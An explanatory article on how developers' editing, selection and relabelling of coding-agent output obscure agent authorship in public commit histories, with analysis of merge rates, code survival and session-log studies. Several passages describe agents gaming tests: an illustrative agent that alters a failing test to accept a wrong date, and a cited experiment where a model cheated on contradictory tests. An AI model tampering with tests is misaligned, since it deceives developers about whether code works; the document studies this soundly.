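# How human editing and selection obscure agent authorship in public commit histories

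## From an agent's session to a public commit

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It can read and edit a project's files, run commands and sometimes save the result to the project's history. Developers adopted these agents quickly from early 2025. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 projects on GitHub, the most common site for hosting code, and estimated that between 22 and 29 percent had adopted an agent by February 2026. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026) found that agents were already ubiquitous in a sample of newly created projects.

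Anyone can read the history of a public GitHub project. It consists of commits, which are recorded states of the project's files, each with dates, a message and an author's name. These histories give an incomplete picture of what agents do in real work, because developers throw away some of what an agent produces, rewrite some of it, combine the pieces and put their own name or the agent's on the result. The published commit shows that result but very little of how it was produced.

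### What an agent does in a session

A session is one stretch of work between a user and a coding agent. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and a program called the harness passes the description to the model together with a list of tools. The model's reply may contain a tool call, which is a structured request to do something such as read a file or run a command. The harness executes the call, asking the user for permission first if the settings require it, and adds the output to the model's next input. This process repeats until a reply marks the task as finished.

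Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes how Claude Code, the company's coding agent, might handle a request to fix failing tests. It might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant source files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. Only the editing step changes the source code, and only changed files can end up in a commit. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers of public projects who had opted into logging. More than 45 percent of the agents' tool calls were shell commands, mostly operations on files and on the project history, and the most common specific request was for help in understanding existing code. A session spent understanding code can be useful and still produce nothing to commit.

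Some users approve each of the agent's actions and interrupt often, while others let it work alone and look at the result. Either way, the session log, which stores the prompts, replies and tool calls, is the fullest account of what happened. Claude Code writes every message, tool use and result to a plain-text file on the user's machine, so the log includes failed attempts.

### What Git stores

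Most projects keep their history with Git, a program that tracks versions of files. A repository contains a project's files and their history. According to Git's documentation, every commit contains the full state of the project's files, the identifiers of its parent commits, an author and a committer, each with a time, and a message. The first commit has no parent, an ordinary commit has one, and a merge commit, which joins separate lines of work, has two or more. Git reconstructs the history by following the links from each commit to its parents.

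Git stores snapshots of files and computes the differences between them on request. If an agent needed ten attempts at a function between two commits, Git keeps only the file as it was before the first attempt and after the last.

Commits also never change. Amending a commit creates a new one with the same parent, and the new commit replaces the old one in the branch. The reflog, a log on the developer's machine, still lists the old commit for a while, but Git does not share reflogs with other copies of the repository and may delete the old commit after its reflog entry expires.

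Git's author and committer fields predate coding agents by many years. *Viewing the Commit History* defines the author as the person who originally wrote the work and the committer as the person who last applied it. The distinction suits a project where one person sends in a change and another adds it. Neither field can credit a second author, so developers use trailers, which are structured lines at the end of the commit message. The "Co-authored-by" trailer gives the further author's name and email address. According to GitHub's *Creating a commit with multiple authors or on behalf of an organization*, users add this line by typing it into the message. An agent that writes its own commit messages can add one too, and a person can delete it because it is ordinary text.

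A branch is a name that points to a commit and moves to each new commit as developers add it. The default branch, often called "main", is the one people get when they copy the repository. A pull request is a proposal on a hosting site such as GitHub to add one branch's commits to another. Developers can review the proposal before accepting it.

### One change on its way to the default branch

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test for a date parser. The agent edits the test so that it accepts the wrong date. The developer notices, tells the agent to restore the test and fix the parser instead, and then renames one variable by hand. Before the fix reaches the default branch of a public project, it can pass through four stages, each with its own record and audience.

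| Stage | What the record holds | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | Current contents of the files; the session log and the agent's snapshots sit outside Git | The developer |
| Local commit | Chosen files, author, committer, dates, message, parents; a reflog of earlier versions | The developer |
| Pushed branch | The commits as they stood when the developer uploaded them, without the reflog | Anyone |
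| Pull request | Description, comments, reviews, commits, test results, proposed differences | Anyone |
| Default branch | The accepted change, as one commit or several | Anyone, and everyone who copies the project |

Most of the interesting events in this example happen in the working files. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it so the user can undo a bad step, and these snapshots are separate from Git. The altered test existed for a few minutes, and unless somebody committed it in that time, Git has no record of it.

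The developer selects which changes to include in the local commit, or asks the agent to do so. The commit contains the repaired parser with the renamed variable, and no field in it distinguishes the developer's variable name from the agent's lines. Before pushing (uploading) the commit, the developer can amend it, rewrite its message or remove a trailer, and nobody else will see the earlier version.

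Outsiders can't see any of the work until the developer pushes a branch, and the developer can still replace that branch with a rewritten one. Once the developer opens a pull request, reviewers may ask for changes, and the developer or the agent may respond with further commits. GitHub's *Pull requests* describes the page reviewers use, which shows the discussion, commits, automated checks and changed files. Outside contributors usually work in a fork, their own copy of the project, and can allow the project's maintainers to push changes to the pull request's branch. One pull request may therefore contain work by an agent, its user and a maintainer. Finally, a maintainer merges the pull request, sometimes with a squash merge, which replaces the separate commits with a single new one.

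Not every change takes this route. A developer working alone often commits straight to the default branch. Cloud agents skip the developer's machine. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, for example, works in a temporary environment on hosted servers and pushes from there. According to GitHub's *Managing agent sessions*, anyone with access to the repository can see the logs of cloud sessions by default, and each commit message links to them, whereas sessions on a developer's own machine are not shared unless the developer chooses to share them.

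Curation is everything people do to agent output before publication: discarding, editing, combining, reordering and relabelling it. Publication here means reaching the default branch of a public repository, so some curation happens in the open, on a pushed branch or in a pull request. Most curation isn't meant to conceal anything. Programmers tidied their own work before sharing it long before they had agents. Curation also includes changes that an agent makes at a person's direction. In the example, the agent restored the test on the developer's orders, and Baumann and colleagues note that agents typically overwrite their own code after a user has pushed back.

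### Three questions about authorship

"Who wrote this?" can mean who typed the lines, who made the decisions, or who gets the credit. The agent typed nearly all of the date parser, but the developer made the most important decision, and who gets the credit depends on the settings.

To find out who wrote each line, researchers need a record of the session so they can compare the agent's edits with the committed files line by line. Baumann and colleagues could do this because the developers they studied had installed Entire.io, a tool that links session logs to commits. In some sessions the agent wrote virtually every committed line, while in others the person wrote all of them and used the agent for explanations, debugging or Git operations.

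Decisions are harder to trace. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) treats the human who directs the work as the author, whatever fraction of the code the agent produced. It does so because the project's quality standard requires someone other than the originator to verify a change, so each change needs a definite originator. This is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but it does not establish that the person in charge made the decisions. Baumann and colleagues describe one type of user who specifies tasks loosely and delegates the decisions to the agent. Written records may not show who made the decisions either. In the scientific software project, AI-generated summaries of session logs abbreviated or obscured the agent's decision-making.

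How a commit credits an agent depends on the tool's convention, and these conventions conflict. Copilot's cloud agent appears as the author of its commits, with the person who started the task as co-author. Claude Code's usual trailer instead lists the agent as co-author, so the same division of labour can produce opposite entries in the author field. A change in convention can also change who gets credit for the same work. Release notes on GitHub used to credit Copilot alone for the pull requests it opened. Since the change announced in GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* (2026), they also name the developer who asked for the work.

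Linux kernel policy separates credit from responsibility. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" trailer, because only a human can legally certify where a contribution comes from, and the human submitter takes full responsibility for it. A different trailer, "Assisted-by", discloses the use of AI and originally had to identify the model. Brauner (2026) shortened it to "Assisted-by: LLM" in *coding-assistants*, a July patch to the policy, arguing that model names gave free advertising to proprietary software companies and added little useful information. That may well be true for kernel maintainers, but the names were useful to researchers who want to compare models.

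A person's name on a commit may show who is accountable for the code more than who wrote it. *It Is Not My Code Anymore* (2026) cites an experiment by Seo, Deldari and Mentis in which 30 participants felt less possession of code as the AI's contribution grew, but their willingness to answer for it in production stayed relatively stable. Pull request reviewers have to guess at authorship and accountability from descriptions, tests, commits and the contributor's behaviour, so *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) studies only perceived authorship, the reviewer's impression of who mainly produced a change.

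### Public commits as evidence about agents

These distinctions matter because researchers use public commits to learn how agents behave outside evaluations. In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits from 2025. They counted a commit as an agent's if an agent's name appeared in the author field or a co-author trailer, which gave 48,563 agent commits. They studied the use of mocks, stand-ins for real components that make a test easier to write but less informative about whether the real components work together. Among commits that changed tests, 36 percent of agent commits added mocks, compared with 26 percent of the others, and Hora and Robbes write that coding agents tend to rely on mocking.

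This is a solid description of the labelled commits, because a manual check of 500 found none mislabelled. Applying it to agents themselves also requires assuming that the developers neither asked for the mocks nor selectively threw out tests without them. Milanese, Salzano and colleagues (2026), in *Testing with Coding Agents*, are more guarded in their comparison of 114,134 merged pull requests. They call one group "agent-supported", point out that the division of labour within it "is not recorded explicitly", and describe the other group as primarily the work of humans. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) tracks quality problems in AI-authored commits, but it covers only commits where a tool left explicit traces in the Git metadata.

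Such studies raise a question about a model's dispositions, its stable tendencies to act in certain ways, such as disabling tests that fail. Training can instil these tendencies. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, along with versions that had first been trained in rules or values, on coding tasks that left room for cheating. It then measured cheating on separate tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. The prior training in rules or values did not prevent the cheating.

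Researchers running an experiment like that see every attempt, but the date parser's public history omits the agent's first one. The developer could have published exactly the same commit if the agent had repaired the parser straight away, so an agent that tampers with tests may leave the same public history as one that does not.

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, call the general problem partial observability: "We can not observe all agent activity, only parts of it." Many commits made with agents bear no sign of them, because some agents do not sign their work, some developers prefer to commit by hand, and others switch the signature off or instruct the agent never to add it. Labeled commits usually contain only the final output, without the prompt that led to it or any indication of how closely the developer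 supervised the agent or edited its code. How much of the process is visible also depends on the product. Robbes and colleagues observed that work with OpenAI's Codex tended to go through its revisions in private before the pull request, while Copilot's revisions took place in public comments. Codex pull requests linked to detailed traces of its sessions, but outsiders could not open the links.

Robbes and colleagues suggest looking for unlabelled agent work through indirect signs, such as unusually thorough commit messages or a sudden change in a project's rate of commits. Such methods may find more of the commits an agent contributed to, but they cannot recover edits that were never committed. Researchers need the session log to see those.

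## Agent work that is discarded before any commit

Developers can discard agent output in several ways, and Git records none of them. The simplest is to reverse an edit by restoring a snapshot, telling the agent to undo it, or typing over it.

Developers can also leave work out when they commit. Git commits only changes that the developer has staged, or marked for inclusion. With partial staging, a developer can include only some of the changed files, or only certain lines within a file. An agent that fixes a date parser might also write a script to reproduce the bug, add logging to two other files and reformat another. The developer could then stage only the parser fix and discard the rest.

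Larger pieces of work disappear in the same way. A developer may let an agent build a feature on a separate branch, decide that the approach was wrong and delete the branch without pushing it. Other sessions end without a commit because the agent got stuck, the user lost patience or the idea turned out to be bad. The public history doesn't show that any of these sessions took place.

### Several attempts, one published result

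Agents make it easy to try the same task more than once. A developer can start three agents on separate copies of a project, compare the results and keep one.

In an invented example, an agent makes three independent attempts at each task, each with a 50 percent chance of success, and the developer can recognise a success. All three attempts fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so if the developer always publishes the best of the three, 87.5 percent of the published results succeed. Anyone judging the agent by these commits would overestimate its success rate per attempt, which is 50 percent.

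If p is the success rate of a single attempt and n is the number of attempts per task, the published success rate is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Commits don't record n, so readers can't calculate p from the published rate alone. A published rate of 87.5 percent could come from an agent that succeeds 87.5 percent of the time and makes one attempt per task, one that succeeds about 65 percent of the time and makes two, or one that succeeds half the time and makes three.

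This kind of selection also shrinks the differences between agents. With three attempts per task, the published results of an agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time succeed 99.2 percent of the time. Its lead over the 50 percent agent falls from 30 points to about 12. If developers publish nothing when all three attempts fail, every published result succeeds, regardless of the agent's success rate.

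The example's assumptions are generous. Attempts by the same model at the same task tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half, extra attempts leave the published rate at 50 percent. The rate also stays at 50 percent if the developer can't tell good results from bad ones and picks at random.

The same arithmetic applies to an agent's bad habits. Suppose an agent tampers with tests in half of its attempts, and the developer runs three attempts and picks a clean one whenever there is one. Tampering then appears in only 12.5 percent of published results. A habit that the developer doesn't notice or mind, such as writing wordy comments, appears at its original rate unless it is correlated with something the developer does care about. The faults that developers look hardest for are therefore likely to be the most underrepresented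 in public commits.

It is hard to say how common this practice is. Robbes and colleagues mention advocates of running agents in parallel, and tools for doing so, but they describe running agents on several tasks at once rather than making several attempts at the same task. Retrying a task sequentially has the same effect on the published record and needs no special tools.

### How much agent code reaches a commit

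The most detailed measurement of discarded code comes from SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues' collection of almost 18,000 logged sessions. The September 2026 version covers 707 repositories and includes more than 229,000 user prompts and 2 million tool calls.

Baumann and colleagues reconstructed the agent's edits to find out what happened to each line. For every changed file, they started from the version in the parent commit and tagged each line as "base". They then replayed the agent's file-changing tool calls in order. After each call, a program compared the file with its previous state and tagged any new lines as "agent". Finally, they checked which of the agent's lines were in the committed version. The replay also shows lines that the agent wrote and later replaced. The replay can be inaccurate when the user and the agent change the same file at the same time, because the log may then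 not match the file's real state.

Baumann and colleagues calculated two rates from these counts:

- Coding efficiency = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines the agent produced × 100
- Code survival rate = agent lines in the commit ÷ agent lines in the agent's final version × 100

Suppose an agent writes 100 lines and then replaces 20 of them with 20 new ones. It has produced 120 lines, and its final version has 100. If the user commits 72 of those 100 lines, coding efficiency is 60 percent and the code survival rate is 72 percent. Coding efficiency is lower because it also counts the 20 lines the agent replaced.

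In SWE-chat, coding efficiency was 59.4 percent and the code survival rate was 65.4 percent. The lines the agents produced ended up as follows:

| Outcome | Share of all lines the agents produced |
|---|---|
| Reached the commit | 59.4% |
| Agent rewrote them | 8.1% |
| User overwrote them | About 2.7% |
| User deleted them or chose not to commit them | 29.8% |

The 2.7 percent is the remainder after subtracting the other shares from 100, and it may be slightly too high. Dividing 59.4 by 65.4 implies that 90.8 percent of the lines remained in the agents' final versions, so the agents would have removed about 9.2 percent themselves rather than 8.1 percent. With either figure, users dropped far more agent code than they rewrote.

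Users are also partly responsible for the agents' own rewriting, which typically follows a complaint, as it did with the altered test in the date-parser example. Users may therefore be responsible for the loss of nearly all of the 40 percent of lines that never reached a commit.

Not all of that 40 percent was bad code. A script that reproduces a bug, for example, is no longer needed once the bug is fixed. High efficiency doesn't show that the code was good, either. In sessions where the agent wrote virtually all of the committed code, efficiency was 65 percent, which Baumann and colleagues note could reflect either better output or less scrutiny from users.

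The method matches lines, so if a user moves an agent's function to another file and rewords it, the replay counts the agent's lines as deleted even though the idea survives. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions by hand. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, in 4 it reappeared with few changes, and in 4 the committed code showed some similarity to the agent's draft. Counting all eight of those cases as surviving code would raise efficiency by about 2.4 percentage points, to just under 62 percent, if they were typical in length.

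The choice of sessions is a bigger source of uncertainty. A session can contribute to several commits, and a commit can include work from several sessions, so it's hard to match lines to sessions. Baumann and colleagues therefore calculated the rates only from sessions with a clear match, which made up 47.7 percent of the total. Work that stretches over many sessions is probably harder than average and is more likely to be excluded, though it's unclear whether users keep more or less of it.

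The rates also exclude sessions in which the user wrote all of the committed code. Agents may have written little in those sessions, but none of what they wrote survived, so including those sessions could only lower the average.

Efficiency was much lower in the first release of SWE-chat, in April 2026, at 44.3 percent. (The discussion section of the September paper still puts it at less than half, which fits only the April figure.) If the calculation stayed the same and the April sessions are still in the data, the newer sessions must have averaged more than 59.4 percent. Agents may have improved over the summer, but changes in the mix of developers, projects and agents could also account for much of the rise. The number of sessions more than tripled, repositories grew from 205 to 707, and Claude Code's share of the sessions fell from 85 to 68.8 percent. Separating these causes would require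 following the same developers over time.

### Sessions that leave no log

SWE-chat also omits sessions in which the user abandons everything the agent produced, because there is no commit to link the log to and the log never reaches the public repository. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes success and efficiency look better than they are.

They calculated how much abandoned sessions missing from the data could lower the average success score. A language model rated how well each session went on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. If the missing sessions made up 10 percent of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would fall to 65.9. At 20 percent it would be 58.6, and at 30 percent 51.2. These shares are hypothetical, and a score of zero is harsh because a user may learn something from an abandoned session and then write the code by hand.

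The same reasoning applies to coding efficiency, except that the effect depends on the share of lines rather than the share of sessions. If abandoned sessions produced 20 percent of all agent-written lines, efficiency across all sessions would be 0.8 × 59.4, or 47.5 percent, because none of those lines reached a commit. A share of about 16 percent would be enough to bring efficiency below 50 percent. Many abandoned sessions may be short, in which case they would affect the average success score more than efficiency.

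The data do include some failures. Baumann and colleagues read the 50 sessions with the lowest ratings and found that the most common problems were users interrupting before the agent had delivered anything meaningful, and agents doing work unrelated to the request. They also remark that users rarely abandon sessions entirely, but the data don't fully support this, because abandoned sessions are the most likely to be missing.

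Together, these problems suggest that 59.4 percent is too high an estimate for all of the agents' work, even among the developers who took part. Adjusting for the hand check of deletions would raise the figure by a couple of percentage points at most, while including the abandoned and excluded sessions would lower it, possibly by much more.

### Private iteration and merge rates

The merge rate, the share of an agent's public pull requests that projects accept, depends heavily on when the user or the agent opens the pull request. This makes it an unreliable measure of how well the agent works.

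PRArena is a website that tracks the merge rates of coding agents' pull requests. According to the programmer Simon Willison, a script searches GitHub every three hours and counts the pull requests it can credit to each agent. Robbes and colleagues report that on 20 October 2025, the merge rate was 86.6 percent for OpenAI's Codex and 63.2 percent for GitHub's Copilot. Excluding drafts, which are pull requests marked as not yet ready for review, raised Copilot's rate to 93.1 percent.

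Copilot opened a draft pull request as soon as it started a task, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent uses better branch names and pull request titles* (2025). Its failed tasks therefore counted against it. Codex's revisions mostly came before the pull request, so its failed tasks often never led to one.

GitHub does not allow drafts to be merged, so every merged pull request had left the draft stage. Of every 100 Copilot pull requests, about 63 had been merged, 5 were ready but unmerged, and 32 were still drafts. Drafts made up almost nine-tenths of Copilot's unmerged pull requests. Some were failures, and others were unfinished when they were counted. Leaving out all drafts is no fairer than including them, because it removes the failures along with the unfinished work. Copilot's merge rate, with or without drafts, does not measure the share of its tasks that succeeded, and neither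 does Codex's.

The difference between the products has since narrowed. GitHub's *Research, plan, and code with Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in March that Copilot could work on a branch without opening a pull request, so users can now go through several revisions before opening one. Any rise in Copilot's merge rate after that could be due to the new workflow alone.

More recent counts use other methods. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) counts closed pull requests in popular Python projects up to November 2025, so it excludes drafts that were still open. *State of the Coding Agent Market* (Amplifying, 2026) reports what it calls settled merge rates for recent pull requests across public GitHub. Its latest edition came out in December.

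| Count | Codex | Copilot | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRArena, all pull requests, October 2025 | 86.6% | 63.2% | No data |
| Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, closed pull requests, to November 2025 | 90.0% | 69.4% | 75.8% |
| Amplifying, November 2026 | 86.4% | 68.4% | 91.6% |
| Amplifying, December 2026 | 84.7% | 67.6% | 91.1% |

Copilot's December figure may be unreliable. Amplifying's weekly count of Copilot pull requests fell from about 12,000 to 170 between the two editions, and its count for Google's agent Jules fell from about 23,000 to 9. Because both counts dropped so sharply at once, a counting error seems more likely than a change in what developers do.

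Copilot trails Codex by roughly 20 points even among closed pull requests. Copilot may do worse work, but its failed drafts also count as rejections when users close them, while the equivalent Codex attempts may never have been public. The agents also work in different settings. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 closed pull requests, 717 of them by hand, and found Copilot and Devin, Cognition's agent, more often in projects with elaborate workflows. Projects more often merged work from Codex and Cursor without discussion. Only 35.7 percent of the rejections reflected a clear failure by the agent, and 33.1 percent had no visible reason.

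A high merge rate may not mean that anyone else looked at the code. Amplifying sampled 268 merged agent pull requests from the summer of 2026, from projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten GitHub stars. Only 44 percent had a human reviewer other than the author, and most of those from Codex and Devin had none. When the same person runs the agent, opens the pull request and merges it, they have probably already decided in private whether to keep the code, and the merge rate mostly reflects how long they wait before opening a pull request.

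Merging isn't a reliable sign of good work either. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Projects merged 57 percent of the closed attempts. The acceptance rate rose from 31–37 percent to 70 percent as the agent's track record in the project improved, but the researchers detected no such difference in the tests or measurements that came with the fixes.

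Qi and colleagues also ran some of the fixes themselves. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 achieved the claimed improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the code down. Of 23 rejected fixes, 6 achieved the claimed improvement. Projects seem to have selected fixes somewhat better than chance, but the comparison is rough because the samples are small and the researchers chose the two groups differently. A speed-up is hard to verify without repeated measurements, which few developers make. For work like this, keeping the best-looking of three attempts may improve the published results far less than the 87.5 percent example suggests.

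## Human edits to agent code before and after merging

Developers often change the agent code they keep before committing it, and the code keeps changing after the merge. They make some of these changes by hand and tell the agent to make others. Sometimes they write the code themselves and use the agent only to commit it. A single commit can contain all of this work.

### Typing and deciding

A line-by-line comparison with the session log would show that the developer in the date-parser example renamed a variable by hand. It would miss the developer's more important contribution, the instruction to restore the test and fix the parser, because the agent typed every resulting line.

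Developers also use agents to commit code the agents did not write. In SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues found that 12.6 percent of prompts asked for Git operations. A developer might write a function alone, then ask the agent to test and commit it. If the agent adds its usual trailer, a study that identifies agent work by trailers will count the developer's function as the agent's.

With a session log, researchers can avoid that mistake by counting lines. Baumann and colleagues used this measure:

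- Agent-authored share = agent lines in the commit ÷ all lines in the commit × 100

The agent-authored share still doesn't measure who made the decisions. For the parser fix, the share is 0 percent if the developer types the code, but 100 percent if the developer makes the same decisions and describes them so precisely that the agent has nothing left to choose. The share can also understate the agent's contribution, as when a developer retypes a solution that the agent worked out.

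Researchers have to read the conversation to find out who decided what the code should do, and even that may not be enough. Claude Code, for example, supports a file named CLAUDE.md, where developers can set out a project's style rules and design principles. A user who has written a rule there does not need to repeat it in a prompt.

### Coding modes and corrections in SWE-chat

Baumann and colleagues sorted sessions into three coding modes according to the agent-authored share.

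| Coding mode | Agent-authored share | Share of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 0% | 25.0% |
| Collaborative | Above 0% but below 99% | 33.9% |
| Vibe coding | 99% or more | 41.1% |

Agents wrote 55.3 percent of the committed lines on average, but in two-thirds of sessions they wrote either nearly all of the lines or almost none. Vibe coding grew from under 20 percent of sessions in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months. These shares may be quite different among other developers, because the data come from early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16 percent of the sessions come from the repository of the tool's maker, Entire.io.

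Vibe coders corrected the agent about as often as other users did. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns (a turn is the agent's work on one prompt), and the rate stayed between 3.5 and 5.2 percent across the three modes. Far more often, users let the agent finish and then objected, which they did after roughly 46 percent of prompts in every mode. Counting interruptions and objections together, users pushed back on 50.2 percent of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

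The objections include corrections, rejections and reports of failure. In one session, a user pointed out that the agent had overlooked a field that was already available. In another, the user reverted work the agent had committed and asked for a completely different approach. After the agent reported a successful fix, a third user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken.

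Users sometimes interrupt the agent before it has changed any code. In Claude Code's planning mode, the agent works out a plan first. The tool call that ends planning made up 0.1 percent of all tool calls but 14.7 percent of the last calls before an interruption. A user who stops the agent at that point can replace its design with a different one, and the agent will still write all of the code.

The rate of pushback is only a rough guide to who made the decisions. A user who writes "it's still broken" has rejected the result but left the solution to the agent. Users may also settle the whole design in a detailed first prompt and never need to object. The labels are uncertain too, since a language model assigned them, and Baumann and colleagues warn against taking them at face value.

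Frequent correction does not mean careful review, either. An automated scanner found that vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 security vulnerabilities per 1,000 added lines, compared with 0.15 for collaborative commits and 0.12 for human-only ones. The difference may reflect the kinds of work done in each mode, but users may also mainly correct the faults they can see. Prompts about user interfaces, where mistakes are usually visible, had one of the highest pushback rates, at 74 percent.

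### Changes to pull requests before merging

Few projects publish session logs. Studies of pull requests cover many more projects, but they have to infer human involvement from commits and comments.

Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, examined 567 pull requests from 157 projects whose descriptions contained the phrase "Generated with Claude Code". Developers opened them between February and April 2025, in the first weeks after Claude Code's release. The researchers matched each one with a pull request by the same person in the same project that did not contain the phrase. Projects merged 475 of the Claude Code pull requests, and 214 of those (45.1 percent) changed between the first submission and the merge.

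In the median revised pull request, the later commits changed 94.3 percent as many lines as the original submission did. Bug fixes went into 47.7 percent of the revised pull requests, documentation changes into 29.0 percent, refactoring (restructuring that doesn't change the code's behaviour) into 27.1 percent and style changes into 23.4 percent. One revision made the program stop when a file operation failed, where the agent's version had only issued a warning. Another raised a version number that the agent had left unchanged.

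Watanabe and colleagues describe much of this as work by human reviewers, but their measure does not show who did it. They counted a pull request as revised if it had more than one commit, and the later commits could come from a reviewer, the user or Claude Code. Claude appeared as co-author in 88 of the 214 revised pull requests and on 298 of the 873 revision commits. The other 126 revised pull requests, 26.5 percent of all merged ones, show no sign that the agent helped with the revisions. This figure is closer to a rate of human editing than the 45.1 percent of merged pull requests that were revised, but it omits those that both a person and the agent revised, and it may include some where the agent's commits lacked a co-author trailer.

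People routinely revise pull requests, whether or not an agent wrote the first version. Of the merged pull requests without the Claude Code phrase, 41.5 percent changed after submission, which was not statistically significantly different from the 45.1 percent of those with it.

A single commit may still include human edits, since the user may have rewritten half of the agent's code before opening the pull request.

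Later studies covered more agents. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, classified the commits in merged pull requests from projects with at least 500 stars. They left out Codex, which does not sign its commits. In the remaining 3,940 pull requests, agents made an average of 78.8 percent of the commits, and 54.1 percent of the pull requests contained only agent commits. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* inspected 364 merged pull requests by hand for visible feedback to the agent or commits by a reviewer, and found one or the other in only 56 (15.4 percent).

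| Agent | Visible feedback or reviewer commits | At least one commit not identified as the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 59.2% (29 of 49) | 48.2% |
| Devin | 23.4% (25 of 107) | 43.1% |
| Cursor | 3.0% (1 of 33) | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | 0% (none of 8) | 60.0% |
| Codex | 0.6% (1 of 167) | Not measurable |

Codex accounts for nearly half of the 364 pull requests, and its users tend to revise in private. Excluding Codex raises the rate of visible human involvement from 15.4 to 27.9 percent.

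The two columns differ widely for Cursor. One likely reason is that the person who ran the agent often adds commits to the same pull request, and these are not reviewer commits. Commits from automated tools and unsigned agent commits also raise the figures in the last column. But a signed agent commit can contain the user's manual edits, which neither study would detect.

A manual check gives a better idea of how often people and agents both contribute. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) report an audit of 325 merged agent pull requests from their previous study. One of the researchers judged who had made the substantive changes, ignoring trivial ones such as renaming. The agent had made them in 67.1 percent of cases, a person in 6.2 percent, and both in 21.8 percent, while the rest were unclear. An audit like this can find code that people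 typed, but changes the agent made on a reviewer's instructions still look like the agent's work.

Such orders seem to be more common than direct edits. *Behind Agentic Pull Requests* (Khelifi, Ouni and Khemaja, 2026), cited in *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026), examines how people intervene in agents' pull requests. Guidance, such as restricting what the agent does or enforcing the project's conventions, made up 58 percent of the interventions, while direct changes to the code made up 17 percent. People intervened in 52 percent of the agent pull requests, compared with 84 percent of the human ones, but intervening in the agent ones took more effort.

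Review comments show the same pattern. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, a 2026 study, compared agent and human pull requests in the same repositories. It found that commands to an agent made up 25.9 percent of people's comments on agent pull requests and 1.6 percent of those on human pull requests. A study that counts only hand-typed changes will therefore miss what people contribute through these commands.

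### How long agent code lasts after merging

People and agents keep changing the code after it is merged into the default branch, so the current version of a project may differ considerably from what the agent submitted. Researchers studying the agent's code need the version from the time of the merge.

Rahman and colleagues tracked 854,139 lines that 2,802 merged pull requests had added to 215 repositories. They followed each line until a later commit changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, at least five months after the line was merged. In their previous study of the same lines, later commits had modified 28.0 percent of the agent lines and 34.5 percent of the human lines by then. These percentages weight each pull request equally and exclude copied or machine-generated files.

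The study compared agent and human lines over time using the hazard ratio. This is the rate at which commits modify agent lines that are still unchanged, divided by the same rate for human lines. A ratio below 1 means that agent lines tend to stay unchanged longer than human lines.

The new study repeated the comparison in 88 ways, varying choices such as how to track a line, what counts as a modification and whether to compare code only within the same repository. It grouped Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code as "human-supervised" and treated Devin separately because users delegate whole tasks to it.

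For the supervised agents, the choices changed the size of the difference but not its direction. Most of these agents' effect comes from Copilot. The main analysis in the previous study gave a hazard ratio of 0.76, so human-supervised lines changed at about three-quarters of the rate of human lines. The only analyses that found human-supervised lines changing sooner tracked blocks of code by line number. That method is unreliable because a line's number changes whenever someone adds code above it. After weighting, only 35.9 percent of the modifications it reported in a hand-checked sample were real.

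### Why the verdict on Devin depends on the error calculation

The result for Devin's code, by contrast, depended on how the analysis treated lines from the same repository. Rahman and colleagues compared code across repositories and, treating every line as independent, found that Devin's lines changed significantly sooner than human ones in 15 of 22 analyses. When they accounted for the tendency of lines in the same repository to change together, this fell to 3 of 22, no more than they got after shuffling the labels at random.

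Suppose Devin adds a module of 3,000 lines to a project, and the team later deletes the module in one commit. The data then contain 3,000 modified lines but only one decision. An analysis that treats each line as an independent observation counts that decision 3,000 times and greatly overstates the certainty of its results.

If lines come in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the variance of a simple average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent lines. Devin contributed 87,634 lines in 412 pull requests, or about 213 lines each. With an assumed correlation of 0.1 within a pull request, the variance is about 22 times as large, and the standard error, its square root, is about 4.7 times as large. An average over the 87,634 lines is then about as precise as one over 4,000 independent lines. Rahman and colleagues grouped lines by repository, which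 makes the groups even larger.

In their data, human pull requests added 96 percent of the copied or generated lines, most of them in a single bundled file. Including these lines and counting every line equally raised the share of human lines that later commits modified from 30.1 to 50.3 percent.

Comparisons across repositories can also mislead, because some projects rewrite their code much more often than others. If Devin works mainly in those projects, its code will seem short-lived for reasons unrelated to its quality. None of the analyses within repositories found a significant difference in how long Devin's code and human code lasted, but they may have included too few repositories to detect a modest one.

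### Conflicting studies of the same question

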